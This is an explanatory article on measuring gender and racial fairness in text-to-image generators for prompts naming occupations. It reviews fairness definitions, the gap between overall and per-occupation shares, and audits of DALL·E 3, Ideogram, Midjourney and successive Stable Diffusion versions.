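# Fairness in text-to-image generation conditioned on concepts such as occupations

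## What it means for an image generator to be fair for one concept

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion or OpenAI's DALL·E 3, turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The prompt "a photo of a nurse" does not mention gender, age or skin tone, so the model has to determine how the nurse looks in all three respects. Researchers who study fairness count how often different groups appear in such pictures and debate how often they should.

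The share of women in generated images depends heavily on the occupation in the prompt. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 10,000 images for each of 32 professions with Stable Diffusion XL, a model from 2023. The software that labelled the faces classified 99.29% of the nurses, 96.48% of the secretaries, 35% of the teachers, 0.48% of the pilots and none of the firefighters as women. It is hard to see what a single figure for this model's depiction of women would describe, so fairness in this field has to be stated separately for each concept, such as nurses or pilots.

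### How a prompt shapes the picture

Current systems each have a text encoder, a network that makes the image, and a compression stage (surveyed in Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*).

The prompt first goes through the text encoder, a neural network already trained on text or on captioned images. The encoder converts the words into long lists of numbers, and prompts with related meanings get similar numbers.

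The picture starts as random noise, like television static. A larger network, trained on a huge collection of pictures with noise added, estimates which part of a noisy picture is noise. It also takes the prompt's numbers as input, so its estimate for the same noisy picture differs between "nurse" and "pilot". The program subtracts a little of the estimated noise and runs the network again on what remains. AlDahoul and colleagues used 40 of these steps for every image. Many programs also make each estimate a second time without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two, a technique called guidance that makes the picture match the prompt more closely. Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands to full size. Some newer models use flow matching, where the network estimates a direction from noise to picture instead of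 the noise itself, but they use the prompt in the same way.

With fixed settings, the picture depends on the prompt and the random noise that generation starts from. Using the prompt "nurse" with new noise produces a different nurse. Repeating this 10,000 times produces a distribution of pictures, in which some fraction of the nurses are women. A different prompt changes the numbers used in every step, so it has its own distribution. Nothing in the procedure forces the fraction of women to be the same for "nurse" and "pilot".

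Skew can enter at any of the stages. If the encoder's numbers for "doctor" lie close to its numbers for men, the picture leans male before any noise is removed. The image network learns the proportions in its training pictures and often exaggerates the imbalances. Smith and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Seshadri and colleagues in which women made up about 10% of the generated images for "engineer", against 25% in the training data. Smith and colleagues also suspect that the compression stage discards details, such as certain skin tones, that were rare in training. They infer this from how compression works and give no measurement of the effect.

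### Shares within a concept and shares overall

A *concept* is what a prompt names or an image depicts, such as an occupation or "a poor person". An *attribute* is the feature whose distribution an evaluator judges, such as gender, race, skin tone or age. Generated people have no identity of their own, so gender and race here mean what a viewer perceives or what a classifier trained on viewers' labels predicts. A *neutral prompt*, such as "a photo of a nurse", names a concept but doesn't specify the attribute.

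The *conditional share*, written $p(a|c)$, is the share of images showing attribute value $a$ among images of concept $c$. For women among Stable Diffusion XL's nurses it is 99.29%. The *overall share*, $p(a)$, is the share of images showing that value across all concepts together. An average connects the two:

$$p(a) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(a|c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the fraction of all images that depict concept $c$, with each image counted under exactly one concept. In a running service, $p(c)$ depends on how often users ask for each concept, such as CEOs or nurses, and the model has no influence on it.

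Suppose a model shows men in 90% of its images of CEOs and 10% of its images of nurses. If users request the two equally often, the overall share of men is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, even though the images for each concept are far from balanced. If 80% of the requests are for CEOs, the overall share becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. An auditor who tracked only the overall share would report that a fair model had become unfair, although only the mix of requests had changed.

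In real data, the overall share of women also depends on which concepts are included. In the images that AlDahoul and colleagues generated, women make up 49% of an equal mix of nurses, secretaries, pilots and firefighters, but only 22% of an equal mix of all 32 professions. The prompt "a photo of a person" gave 35%, which is the conditional share for the concept "person" rather than the model's true overall share.

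If every conditional share is 50%, the overall share is 50% under any pattern of demand, because the formula makes it an average of the conditional shares. Similarly, if every concept's share lies between 45% and 55%, so does the overall share. The reverse is not true, since the example of CEOs and nurses shows that the overall share can be 50% when the share for each concept is not. But if a model's overall share stays at 50% under *every* possible pattern of demand, its share must be 50% for each concept, because one possible pattern is that everybody asks for the same concept, such as CEOs. Anyone who wants an overall balance that survives changes in demand is therefore also asking for balance within each concept.

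Concepts that nobody has tested are a harder problem. The conditional shares are separate terms in the sum, so fixing some of them leaves the others free to vary. A model could show 50% women for each of a hundred audited occupations and 2% for one that nobody has audited. No audit can cover every concept. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) took 3,495 social categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and a prompt can combine any of these with a place, an activity or an adjective.

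The same network generates all the images, so good results for tested occupations may well be evidence about untested ones, but how strong that evidence is remains an empirical question. An early comparison suggests that a simple rule such as "the model exaggerates the skew in its training data" is unreliable. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack et al., 2023) compared the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5, now an old model, with a sample of its training images for 150 occupations. The gender skew was larger in the output than in the training images for 56% of the occupations, about the same for 22% and smaller for 22%.

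Adding one adjective to a prompt can reverse which gender an image generator depicts more often. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) found that image generators depicted women less often than men for "competent person", but more often for "person" and "warm person". An auditor who checked only "person" would have concluded that these systems favour women.

### Equal shares, mirrored shares and equal quality

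So far "balanced" has meant a 50/50 split, but many people would dispute that fairness requires this. Smith and colleagues sort the definitions of fairness in the literature into three families.

Under *equal shares*, or demographic parity, half of the generated nurses should be women and half men, regardless of the proportions among real nurses. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) defines this with a tolerance $\delta$, the largest allowed difference between the shares of any two groups. If $\delta$ is 10 percentage points, the most uneven split allowed between women and men is 55% to 45%.

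*Mirrored shares*, or proportional representation, take the target from a real population, usually a country's workforce statistics. Generators of a few years ago did badly by this standard. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations fell within ±5% of the US workforce figures. An overall share is no use here because the target differs by occupation. The correct overall share depends on which occupations users request, so 50% would be correct only by coincidence.

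Fairness also depends on which distribution the model is supposed to match. Vérine and colleagues compare a model's shares with those of a reference distribution, which in their experiments is a dataset. A model could match its training data exactly even though both misrepresent the people who do the job.

The choice between these two targets predates image generators. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) described three options for image search: balance the genders, match reality, or continue to exaggerate stereotypes, which users may rate as better results. The paper did not choose among them. Unless an occupation's workforce is evenly split, a generator cannot both show equal shares and match the workforce, and the right target depends on what the pictures are for.

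But counting people does not measure how they are portrayed. Kay and colleagues found that image search results for "construction worker" included women, but the images tended to be sexualised caricatures of women who almost certainly did not do the job. A search engine could make women half of its results with such images. More generally, raters found images that matched an occupation's majority gender more professional and competent-looking than images that went against it.

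*Equal quality*, which Smith and colleagues call performance parity, is the family that looks past the count. It requires a model to do its work equally well for each group, for instance in how realistic the images are or how closely they follow the prompt. Vérine and colleagues give a precise version, *equalized generative treatment*. Let $P_a$ be the distribution of real images of group $a$, and $Q_a$ the distribution of the model's images of that group. A divergence $D_f(P_a \| Q_a)$ is a number that is zero when the two distributions coincide and larger the more they differ; the function $f$ determines which kinds of difference weigh most. The model satisfies the definition, with tolerance $\delta$, if for every two groups $a$ and $a'$

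$$\left| D_f(P_a \| Q_a) - D_f(P_{a'} \| Q_{a'}) \right| \le \delta.$$

In words: the model may miss reality, but it has to miss by about the same amount for everyone.

A model can match the reference's group shares and still reproduce some groups much worse than others. When the shares match, the model's total divergence is the average of the groups' divergences, weighted by group size, and this average can hide differences between groups, just as the overall share did. Vérine and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and a total divergence of 1. Both groups could have a divergence of about 1, or one could have 0.02, meaning the model reproduces it almost perfectly, and the other 1.98, meaning the model hardly reproduces it at all. They also prove that for any total divergence within the possible range, and any gap smaller than that total, some model has exactly the right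 shares but a divergence for one group that exceeds every other group's by at least that gap.

A theorem of this kind shows what is possible, but real models might never come close to it. So they also tested diffusion models trained on portrait photographs, discarding surplus images until the shares of men and women were as required. Precision, roughly the fraction of generated images that could pass for members of the real collection, still differed between men and women by up to 3.2 percentage points. Recall, the fraction of the real collection's variety that the model can reproduce, differed by up to 7.7 points. These gaps are noticeable but far smaller than the theorem allows.

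A model that drew both groups equally badly would still be fair in this sense. When Vérine and colleagues retrained one model to concentrate on whichever group it served worse, the gap between the groups in combined precision and recall fell from 2.2 points to 0.3, but recall for the better-served group dropped from 91.7% to 86.6%.

Their portraits also showed people in general rather than people in one occupation. To apply the definition to nurses, an evaluator would have to compare generated male nurses with photographs of real male nurses, and generated female nurses with photographs of real female nurses. Each further concept would need a new set of reference photographs. Counting takes far less work, which is probably one reason so many audits only count. The reference photographs can also contain stereotypes. Weinmann and colleagues found that generated women smiled more intensely and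 tilted their heads more than generated men. If the real photographs show the same differences, a model that reproduces them exactly gets a perfect score.

### What viewers take from the pictures

People rarely see a model's whole output. Someone who asks for pictures of accountants sees only those pictures, so another user's pictures of nurses do not balance them. The conditional share is therefore the one that could shape beliefs about an occupation, and several experiments suggest that it does, at least a little and for a short time.

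Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of workers in an occupation were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people a page of image search results with a manipulated gender ratio and asked again. On average, the images accounted for about 7% of the second answer, and the person's earlier belief accounted for most of the rest. Replacing a page of men with a page of women would therefore raise the estimate by about seven percentage points. This effect is small, but it comes from a single page seen moments before the question. Kay and colleagues cite cultivation theory, which concerns the effects of long-term television viewing, as a reason to expect repeated exposure to add up, but they did not test that.

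Guilbeault and colleagues had people search Google for descriptions of occupations, some for images and others for text, and then rate which gender they associated with each occupation. Among the 423 people who completed the experiment, those who searched for images had stronger gender associations. Text can describe a doctor without indicating gender, which is hard to do in a photograph.

Both of those experiments used pictures from the web, whereas AlDahoul and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) used generated ones. Their participants looked at six images of accountants, tailors or mathematicians and then estimated what percentage of people in that job in the United States are men. Participants who saw six men gave higher estimates than people who had seen no images, and those who saw three men and three women gave lower ones. Labeling the images as the work of an AI or of an artist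 made no significant difference. However, participants had to state the perceived gender of each person before giving their estimate, which must have made gender more conspicuous than it would be to someone leafing through a brochure. The researchers also treat a lower estimate as less biased, but whether it is more accurate depends on the actual percentage of men in the job.

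## Ideogram and DALL·E 3: a balanced average that hides skewed occupations

The first large audits of how image generators depict occupations appeared in 2023. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi et al.) found that Stable Diffusion exaggerated existing gender and racial imbalances. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni et al.) compared three models on about 150 occupations.

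Later audits mostly kept the method of requesting pictures of many occupations and counting who appears in them. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) used it to compare DALL·E 3 with Ideogram 1.0, a commercial generator that anyone could try for free. They made the pictures in March and April 2024, so the results describe old models. But their way of choosing occupations makes it unusually easy to see how a model can be balanced on average while being skewed in most individual occupations.

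The researchers took occupations with at least 300 workers from Statistics Finland's employment figures for 2020 and sorted them by women's share of the workforce into five groups of 15 to 20. The prompts were as short as possible. Ideogram received only the name of the occupation, such as "Speech therapist", while DALL·E 3, used through ChatGPT, received "An image of a speech therapist." Each tool made four images per occupation, for a total of 680 across both tools. The researchers discarded images without a usable face, such as firefighters in helmets, which left 291 from Ideogram and 311 from DALL·E 3. They then noted by eye whether the person in each image looked like a man or a woman, along with expression, clothing and signs of ageing.

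The table gives the number of images that showed women and their share of all usable images in the group.

| Women's share of the Finnish workforce | Ideogram | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 56 (98.3%) | 29 (46.8%) |
| 60–90% | 46 (64.8%) | 7 (8.9%) |
| 40–60% | 31 (48.4%) | 2 (3.2%) |
| 10–40% | 16 (34.8%) | 0 (0.0%) |
| Under 10% | 4 (7.6%) | 1 (1.8%) |
| All occupations | 153 of 291 (52.6%) | 39 of 311 (12.5%) |

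### Why Ideogram counts as balanced

Ideogram's overall share of women was 52.6%, close enough to half to pass almost any test of that average. Yet it showed hardly any men in the jobs that women dominate and hardly any women in the jobs that men dominate. For occupations in which women are under 40% of the workforce, it produced 20 women in 99 images.

The overall figure comes largely from the list of occupations. The researchers took similar numbers of occupations from all five groups, so jobs dominated by women and jobs dominated by men roughly cancel out. Ideogram's percentages imply 57, 71, 64, 46 and 53 usable images in the five groups, or 291 in total. If women's real share lay in the middle of each band, at 95%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 5%, a model that matched the workforce perfectly would show about 154 women in 291 images, compared with Ideogram's 153.

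Leppälampi and colleagues call Ideogram's representation balanced and fair. They cite the overall share and the share in each of the five groups, which falls within that group's band in the Finnish statistics. Their judgement assumes that the images should mirror the Finnish workforce. If the target were equal shares, Ideogram would do badly, because its images of the most female and most male groups are over 40 percentage points away from an even split.

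Even as a test of whether the images mirror real gender shares, the comparison is loose. The band from 60% to 90% is wide, and each group's share is an average over 15 to 20 occupations, so the group at 64.8% could contain one job with only women and another with mostly men. Four images per occupation are too few to show whether it does. If a model's true share for some job were exactly 50%, all four people would still have the same gender one time in eight. The target is also specific to Finland. Leppälampi and colleagues point out that some professions would fall into a different group in another country, so Ideogram could match Finland's shares but not those of other countries.

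### A skew towards men in every group

Unlike Ideogram, DALL·E 3 has a skew that is visible in its overall average. The share of women is 12.5% overall and below half in every group. The size of the skew depends on the group and on the target.

In occupations where more than 90% of Finnish workers are women, DALL·E 3 showed women in 46.8% of images and Ideogram in 98.3%. DALL·E 3's share is close to an equal split, so an auditor who used that standard and tested only these jobs would have approved DALL·E 3 and rejected Ideogram.

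The *amplification gap* is the share of women in generated images of an occupation minus their share in its workforce, in percentage points. For occupations that are 60–90% female, women make up 8.9% of DALL·E 3's images, so the group's gap is between −51 and −81 points. For occupations that are less than 10% female, the gap can't be worse than about −8 points, because women hold so few of those jobs. A model that draws men almost regardless of the prompt therefore looks accurate for occupations where men hold nearly all the jobs.

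Leppälampi and colleagues suggest that Ideogram did better because it returned four varied pictures for each prompt, while DALL·E 3 needed a new request for every picture. This might explain some mixing within an occupation, but not why Ideogram's shares follow the workforce from 98.3% down to 7.6%. A tool that simply varied its pictures would have shown more men in the most female-dominated jobs.

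Matching the workforce also did not make Ideogram's portrayals of men and women equal. It gave 45% of the men wrinkles or grey hair, but only 19% of the women. Only one of DALL·E 3's 39 women showed any sign of ageing. Women also smiled far more often than men in both tools' images. Occupation could explain part of this difference, since care work may call for more smiling, but not all of it. In the two groups where women are the majority of workers, 82% of Ideogram's women smiled, compared with 50% of its men. For DALL·E 3, the figures were 72% and 40%.

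The researchers also added "student" or "professor" to eleven of the prompts, as in "Chemistry student". Ideogram showed women in 21 of 38 images of students and 13 of 43 images of professors. DALL·E 3 showed a woman in one of 43 images of students and one of 43 images of professors. Ideogram's share of women therefore depends on the person's rank, so a single share for a field such as chemistry is too broad.

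### Other audits of DALL·E 3

In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) generated 50 images for each of 30 professions and sorted them by hand. DALL·E 3 showed more women than men in 28 of the 30 professions. Women made up 82% of its surgeons, 78% of its CEOs and 76% of its scientists.

The two lists of occupations differ, but that can't account for a reversal this large. Hammad and Sowah used OpenAI's API, while the other study used ChatGPT. The API returned a rewritten version of each prompt along with the image. For example, it had turned "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a white coat. The main reason for the gap is probably that ChatGPT and the API rewrote prompts differently, or that OpenAI made a change between the two experiments, but neither paper tests this.

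A third audit, *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026), found a result between those of the other two. It tested five models on 151 occupations, using prompts in English and German and software to label the faces. DALL·E 3 produced about as many men as women overall, but the gender split for individual prompts was on average 0.195, or about 20 percentage points, away from 50/50. This was the lowest deviation of the five models. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.381.

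DALL·E 3's deviation of 20 points may not mean that its balanced total also hides skewed occupations. Klassert and colleagues generated only four images per prompt, and four images often split three to one by chance. If they calculated each score from four images, a generator with a true share of 50% for every prompt would have an average deviation of 19 points, so DALL·E 3's result would be hard to distinguish from perfect balance.

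Depending on the audit, DALL·E 3 drew women in an eighth of the images, about half of them, or a clear majority. The model's name alone doesn't identify what an auditor measured. The prompt, the date and how the auditor accessed the model also matter, and a company can change some of these without renaming the model.

Hammad and Sowah also tested Meta's Emu and found it more balanced than the two Stable Diffusion models. The result resembles Ideogram's. Emu's images of computer engineers were close enough to an even gender split that chance could explain the difference. But 98% of its CEOs and 88% of its doctors were men, and 82% of its nurses were women. An equal mix of its doctors and nurses would be 47% female. Both Stable Diffusion models produced only male doctors and only female nurses, so an equal mix from either would be exactly half women.

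Hammad and Sowah compared the images for each model and profession with an even split. They could test only 119 cases because one model responded to "an Architect" with pictures of buildings. Of these cases, 110 differed significantly from 50/50. The published probabilities fit samples of 100 images rather than 50, which overstates the evidence, but the skews are mostly so large that over 100 of the cases would remain significant with 50 images.

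### Midjourney with one image per occupation

Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, gave Midjourney, another commercial generator, prompts that named 67 occupations without specifying a gender. Midjourney drew 55 men, 11 women and one person whose gender was unclear. The women were a nurse, a dental hygienist, a hairdresser, an assistant, an interior designer, a teacher, a flight attendant, a newscaster, a model, a florist and a cheerleader.

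One image per occupation can't establish a conditional share for any of them, since a second newscaster might well have been a man. Across all the occupations, though, a split as uneven as 55 to 11 would occur by chance about four times in a hundred million if Midjourney's share were 50% for every occupation. The eleven occupations it drew as women also look far from random. US statistics give women's share for eight of them, and women hold between 74% and 95% of the jobs in seven. The exception is newscaster, at 41%. If Midjourney drew women at the same low rate for every job, they would have been as likely to appear as pilots or plumbers as they were to appear as nurses.

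Kamali and colleagues also described each job without naming it, for example replacing "doctor" with "someone who helps people in hospital". The number of women doubled to 22. Thirteen occupations, including astronaut, architect and firefighter, switched from a man to a woman, and two switched the other way. With single images, some switches would happen by chance, but chance alone should produce roughly equal numbers in both directions, so the new wording clearly had an effect. It is less clear whether it made Midjourney fairer to doctors, because many people who help in hospitals are nurses. The description may have produced more women partly by asking for a different concept.

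### Audits published in 2026

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent audits by occupation, covers four models whose weights anyone can download: FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and two versions of Stable Diffusion. It used each model to generate 180 images for each of 92 occupations, placing people in a setting that fits the job, in an unrelated setting, or in none. A language model then labeled the images.

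All four models showed nurses as women in 99% of images and mechanics as men in 94% to 100%. The setting made little difference. For nurses, the share of women varied by an average of 2.5 percentage points across the three conditions. This suggests that a result for "nurse" often carries over to a nurse in an unusual setting, which helps auditors because they can't test every combination of job and place. It also suggests that adding detail to the scene is unlikely to make the people shown more varied. However, Kolli and colleagues chose these occupations to illustrate persistent associations, so other jobs may be more sensitive to the setting.

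Audits of the newest commercial models are scarce. Meow Apps (2026), a software developer's blog, ranks OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 among the best generators of December 2026, but no substantial count by occupation seems to exist for either. Research on their predecessors is mostly about other questions. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images with GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic", and found that OpenAI's model favoured men while Google's favoured women. Pooling the two models' results would partly cancel these opposite skews, as pooling occupations does for Ideogram.

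Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, tested models released in 2026, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2. They gave the models short situations involving two people, without specifying who did what, and checked whether the models filled the gap with a stereotype. Counting men and women in portraits would not detect this kind of bias. With English prompts, Nano Banana 2 produced stereotypes in 17% of photographs but in 45% of four-panel comics. In one story, a truck driver failed to help because of incompetence, while an optometrist failed because of a heavy workload.

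The closest thing to an occupational audit of a 2026 product is a small experiment with ChatGPT, reported in Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026). In April, the writer requested one image for each of 11 roles. Seven showed men, including the doctor, the CEO and the construction worker. The nurse, teacher, flight attendant and scientist were women. When the writer repeated the requests with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, ChatGPT produced women for at least 10 of the 11 roles (the article contradicts itself about the line cook), most of them with the same short dark hair. One image per role in each round is too few to estimate the gender split for any role, but the change is large enough to suggest that the instruction replaced one default with another instead of producing a mix.

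## Twenty occupations in four generations of Stable Diffusion

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared successive versions of Stable Diffusion, namely 1.5, 2.1, XL (SDXL) and 3 Medium, which appeared between 2022 and 2024. Audits that compare products from different companies can't show whether image generators become fairer over time, because the products differ in too many other ways. All four models are old now, but the series shows how conditional shares can change from one version to the next.

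The 20 occupations include ten historically dominated by men in the United States, such as programmer and pilot, and ten historically dominated by women, such as nurse and teacher. Gupta and Brown wrote five neutral prompts for each, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse". Each of the four models produced 20 images per prompt, or 100 per occupation, for a total of 8,000 images. DeepFace, an attribute classifier (a model that labels the apparent gender, race or age of a face), then sorted the people into men and women. For comparison, the researchers used US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for women's share of each occupation in 2023.

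Some of the table's figures for the two groups of ten are calculated from the published averages. Sensitivity to wording is the standard deviation of men's share across the five prompts, averaged over the occupations.

| | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all 20 occupations | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Men, ten male-dominated occupations | 93.8% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 95.0% |
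| Men, ten female-dominated occupations | 60.2% | 58.9% | 65.5% | 45.2% |
| Average distance from a 50/50 split (points) | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| Average amplification gap (points) | −27.1 | −27.6 | −31.2 | −20.4 |
| Sensitivity to wording (points) | 9.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 13.3 |

Overall, 76.4% of the images show men. In the US workforce, women's shares of these 20 occupations average 50%, so images that matched the workforce would show men about half the time.

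SD 3 Medium's overall share of men is the closest to half of any version, but its average distance from an even split across occupations is no lower than SD 1.5's. It drew mostly women for seven of the ten female-dominated occupations, compared with two to four in the earlier versions. In the overall share, these occupations offset those drawn mostly as men, but the average distance counts each occupation's skew in either direction.

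The average amplification gap adds no information to the model's overall share of women. Averaging 20 differences gives the same number as subtracting one average from the other, so each figure in that row is roughly that share minus 50 points.

### Better on average, worse for pilots

Almost all of the improvement from SDXL to SD 3 Medium came from the female-dominated occupations, where men's share fell by 20 points. In the male-dominated occupations, it fell by only 1.5 points, to 95%, still slightly higher than in SD 1.5. Men actually hold about 80% of those jobs.

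The change in the share of men varied by occupation. Teachers were 76–83% men in the three older versions and 45% in SD 3 Medium, and social workers fell from 71–80% to 45%. Pilots rose from 80–88% to 98%. Programmers stayed at 97–100% and engineers at 96–97%.

In an average, gains elsewhere can easily outweigh a setback of that size. Each occupation makes up a twentieth of the images, so the change for teachers lowers the overall share of men by at least 1.5 percentage points, while the change for pilots raises it by at most 0.9. A flight school that switched to SD 3 Medium for its brochures would have got fewer images of women, even though that version does better overall.

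The comparison for pilots also depends on the target. SD 3 Medium is clearly further from an even split than the older versions. But women are only 9% of US pilots, and compared with that share, the older versions showed 3 to 11 percentage points too many women and SD 3 Medium shows 7 too few, so the error changed direction but stayed about the same size.

Gupta and Brown point out that SDXL, the most skewed of the four, is also one of the most widely used. They call this a deployment gap, because improvements in later versions don't help people who keep using an earlier one. Their results for race also give little reason to assume newer versions are fairer. DeepFace labelled 56.7% of the people in SD 1.5's images as white and 62.0% of those in SD 3 Medium's. Race also varied by occupation. Across the four versions, white people made up 46.8% of the social workers and 68.8% of the judges.

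### Gaps of sixty points

The largest amplification gaps are in occupations where women hold most of the jobs. Women are 82% of US social workers but 22% of those SD 2.1 generated, a gap of −60 points (the paper reports −62). They are 92% of hair stylists but 31% of those SDXL generated, and 74% of teachers but 17% of those SD 2.1 generated.

These gaps are probably too large, because other counts of the same models found far more women. DeepFace labelled 35% to 42% of the nurses in every version as men, whereas AlDahoul and colleagues found that over 99% of SDXL's nurses were women. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reports that all of SD 1.5's nurses were women with each of four prompts. It also reports 58% to 87% women among SD 1.5's teachers, compared with at most 24% in Gupta and Brown's count.

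A much larger audit by Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found a similar pattern in SD 3 Medium. It tested 575 occupations on that model, two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two of Flux. On average, 96% of the people generated for nursing jobs and 90% of those for social jobs were women.

The counts do match for jobs where almost everybody looks male. Seshadri and colleagues found at most 1% women among SD 1.5's programmers, and DeepFace found none. A classifier that mistakes many women for men would be expected to match other counts for these jobs but not for jobs with many women. One of the two researchers checked 50 of DeepFace's labels by eye and agreed with 48, but a random sample of that size would contain only two or three nurses.

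It is therefore doubtful that these models really draw mostly men in jobs that women dominate. The changes between versions are more believable, as long as DeepFace makes similar mistakes on all four versions' images.

### Cleaners and scientists

For some concepts, the workforce figure is itself uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has no category for "cleaner". It counts janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) separately from maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89% women). Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. Women made up 8% of SD 3 Medium's cleaners, which is 38 points below that average. The pictures may mostly show janitors, in which case the gap is −21 points. If they show housekeepers, it is −81.

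Gupta and Brown count cleaners among the female-dominated occupations, although women make up less than half of cleaners in their benchmark. Including cleaners raises the average share of men in that group's images across the four versions from about 54% to 57.6%.

"Scientist" has a similar problem. Women are 48% of workers in the broad category of life, physical and social science, but about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. Women made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists drawn by the four versions. A model at 18% is about 2 points below the figure for physicists and 57 points below the one for psychologists. Gupta and Brown argue that these ambiguities don't change the direction of their findings. They are right, because the models show too few women even by the lowest of these benchmarks, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on which job the word is supposed to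 mean.

Comparing broader categories doesn't solve this. Klassert and colleagues could not match their 151 job titles to German employment statistics, so they compared whole sectors, such as technical and engineering work. They found no general exaggeration of the German figures. But within a sector, jobs with too many men can offset jobs with too many women. Their German totals also appear to include prompts with the feminine form of the job title, which explicitly specify a woman.

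### The effect of wording

Later versions were more sensitive to prompt wording. The standard deviation of men's share across the five prompts rose from 9.6 percentage points in SD 1.5 to 13.3 in SD 3 Medium. An auditor who used only "a photo of a teacher" could therefore find a noticeably different share of men from one who asked for a headshot.

Part of this variation is due to chance. With 20 images per prompt, a model whose true share was 50% for all five wordings would still score around 10. The increase is harder to attribute to chance, which should add about as much to SD 1.5's score as to SD 3 Medium's because their shares are, on average, about equally far from 50%.

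Seshadri and colleagues generated up to 500 images per prompt, so chance affects their results much less. Averaging their published figures for SD 1.5 gives a standard deviation of 9.2 points across four prompts, which suggests that an effect of this size is real. The effect varies greatly between occupations. Nurses were all women with every wording, while attorneys were 12% women with "a portrait photo of an attorney" and 68% with "a photo of an attorney at work". A share of women close to 0% or 100% leaves little room for variation, which may be why Gupta and Brown found the male-dominated occupations less sensitive to wording.

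Near-synonyms can differ just as much. When prompted for a photo of the face of a scientist, SD 1.5 generated women 23% of the time, compared with 77% for a researcher. Readers of an audit that includes only one of these words therefore learn little about the other.

The language of the prompt also affects who appears in the images. Klassert and colleagues found that 68% of the faces SD 3 Medium generated from English prompts looked white, compared with 97% for German prompts. German prompts that named the occupation directly also produced over 80% men, perhaps because the standard job titles are grammatically masculine. In both languages, prompts that described the job or asked for a group of workers produced less skew than prompts that named one worker.

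### A small test of GPT-image-1

Gupta and Brown also made 100 images with GPT-image-1, a 2025 OpenAI model that now has successors. DeepFace labelled 80% of its programmers, 70% of its firefighters and 65% of its cleaners as men. Every version of Stable Diffusion had at least 97%, 94% and 80% for these jobs. All of GPT-image-1's construction workers were labelled as men, and its share of men among nurses matched that of SD 1.5. Across the five occupations, GPT-image-1 averaged 70% men, compared with 84% for Stable Diffusion. The paper's text gives 68.5% for GPT-image-1, which is impossible with 100 images.

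The researchers call this comparison exploratory. It used only one prompt and 20 images per occupation, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The images also had a higher resolution than Stable Diffusion's. Gupta and Brown picked the five occupations for which they considered Stable Diffusion's results most stereotyped, so almost any other model had a good chance of looking less stereotyped.

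### Does the model exaggerate its training data?

A gap between the generated images and the workforce could come from the model or from its training data. Seshadri and colleagues compared images from SD 1.4 and 1.5 with the training images, which come from LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training images whose captions contained the job title. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify the people in both sets as women or men.

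Let $T$ be the percentage of women in the training images for an occupation and $G$ the percentage in the generated ones. Amplification relative to the training data is then

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|.$$

$A$ is positive if the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. Smith and colleagues cite illustrative round figures for engineers of 25% women in the training images and 10% in the generated ones, which makes $A$ 40 − 25, or 15 points. The paper's appendix gives 20.6% for the training images and between 0% and 10.6% for the generated ones, depending on the version and prompt.

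Across all the occupations, amplification in SD 1.4 averaged 12.57 points. But about 60% of the captions indicated the person's gender, whereas the prompts deliberately did not. Caption writers also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics indicated gender, compared with only 30% of those for male mechanics. A caption that just says "mechanic" is therefore more likely to accompany a picture of a man, and a neutral prompt resembles that kind of caption.

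For engineers, this explains the whole difference. Women appear in about 40% of the training images whose captions indicate gender and in 10% of those whose captions don't, the same as their share in the generated images. Seshadri and colleagues then used more closely matched texts to repeat the comparison for all the occupations.

| Texts in the comparison | Average amplification in SD 1.4 (points) |
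|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't indicate gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't indicate gender | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

Selecting captions similar to the prompt also changes what the job title means. Captions containing "president" often refer to the head of a company or a sports organisation, but those most similar to the prompt are mostly about heads of state, which is also what the generated images mostly show.

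About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the captions resemble the prompts and don't indicate gender. Someone who types "engineer" still gets very few women, but probably because the model has learned from captions that "engineer" without further detail usually means a man. If so, rewriting the training captions to resemble real prompts might reduce the skew. Seshadri and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

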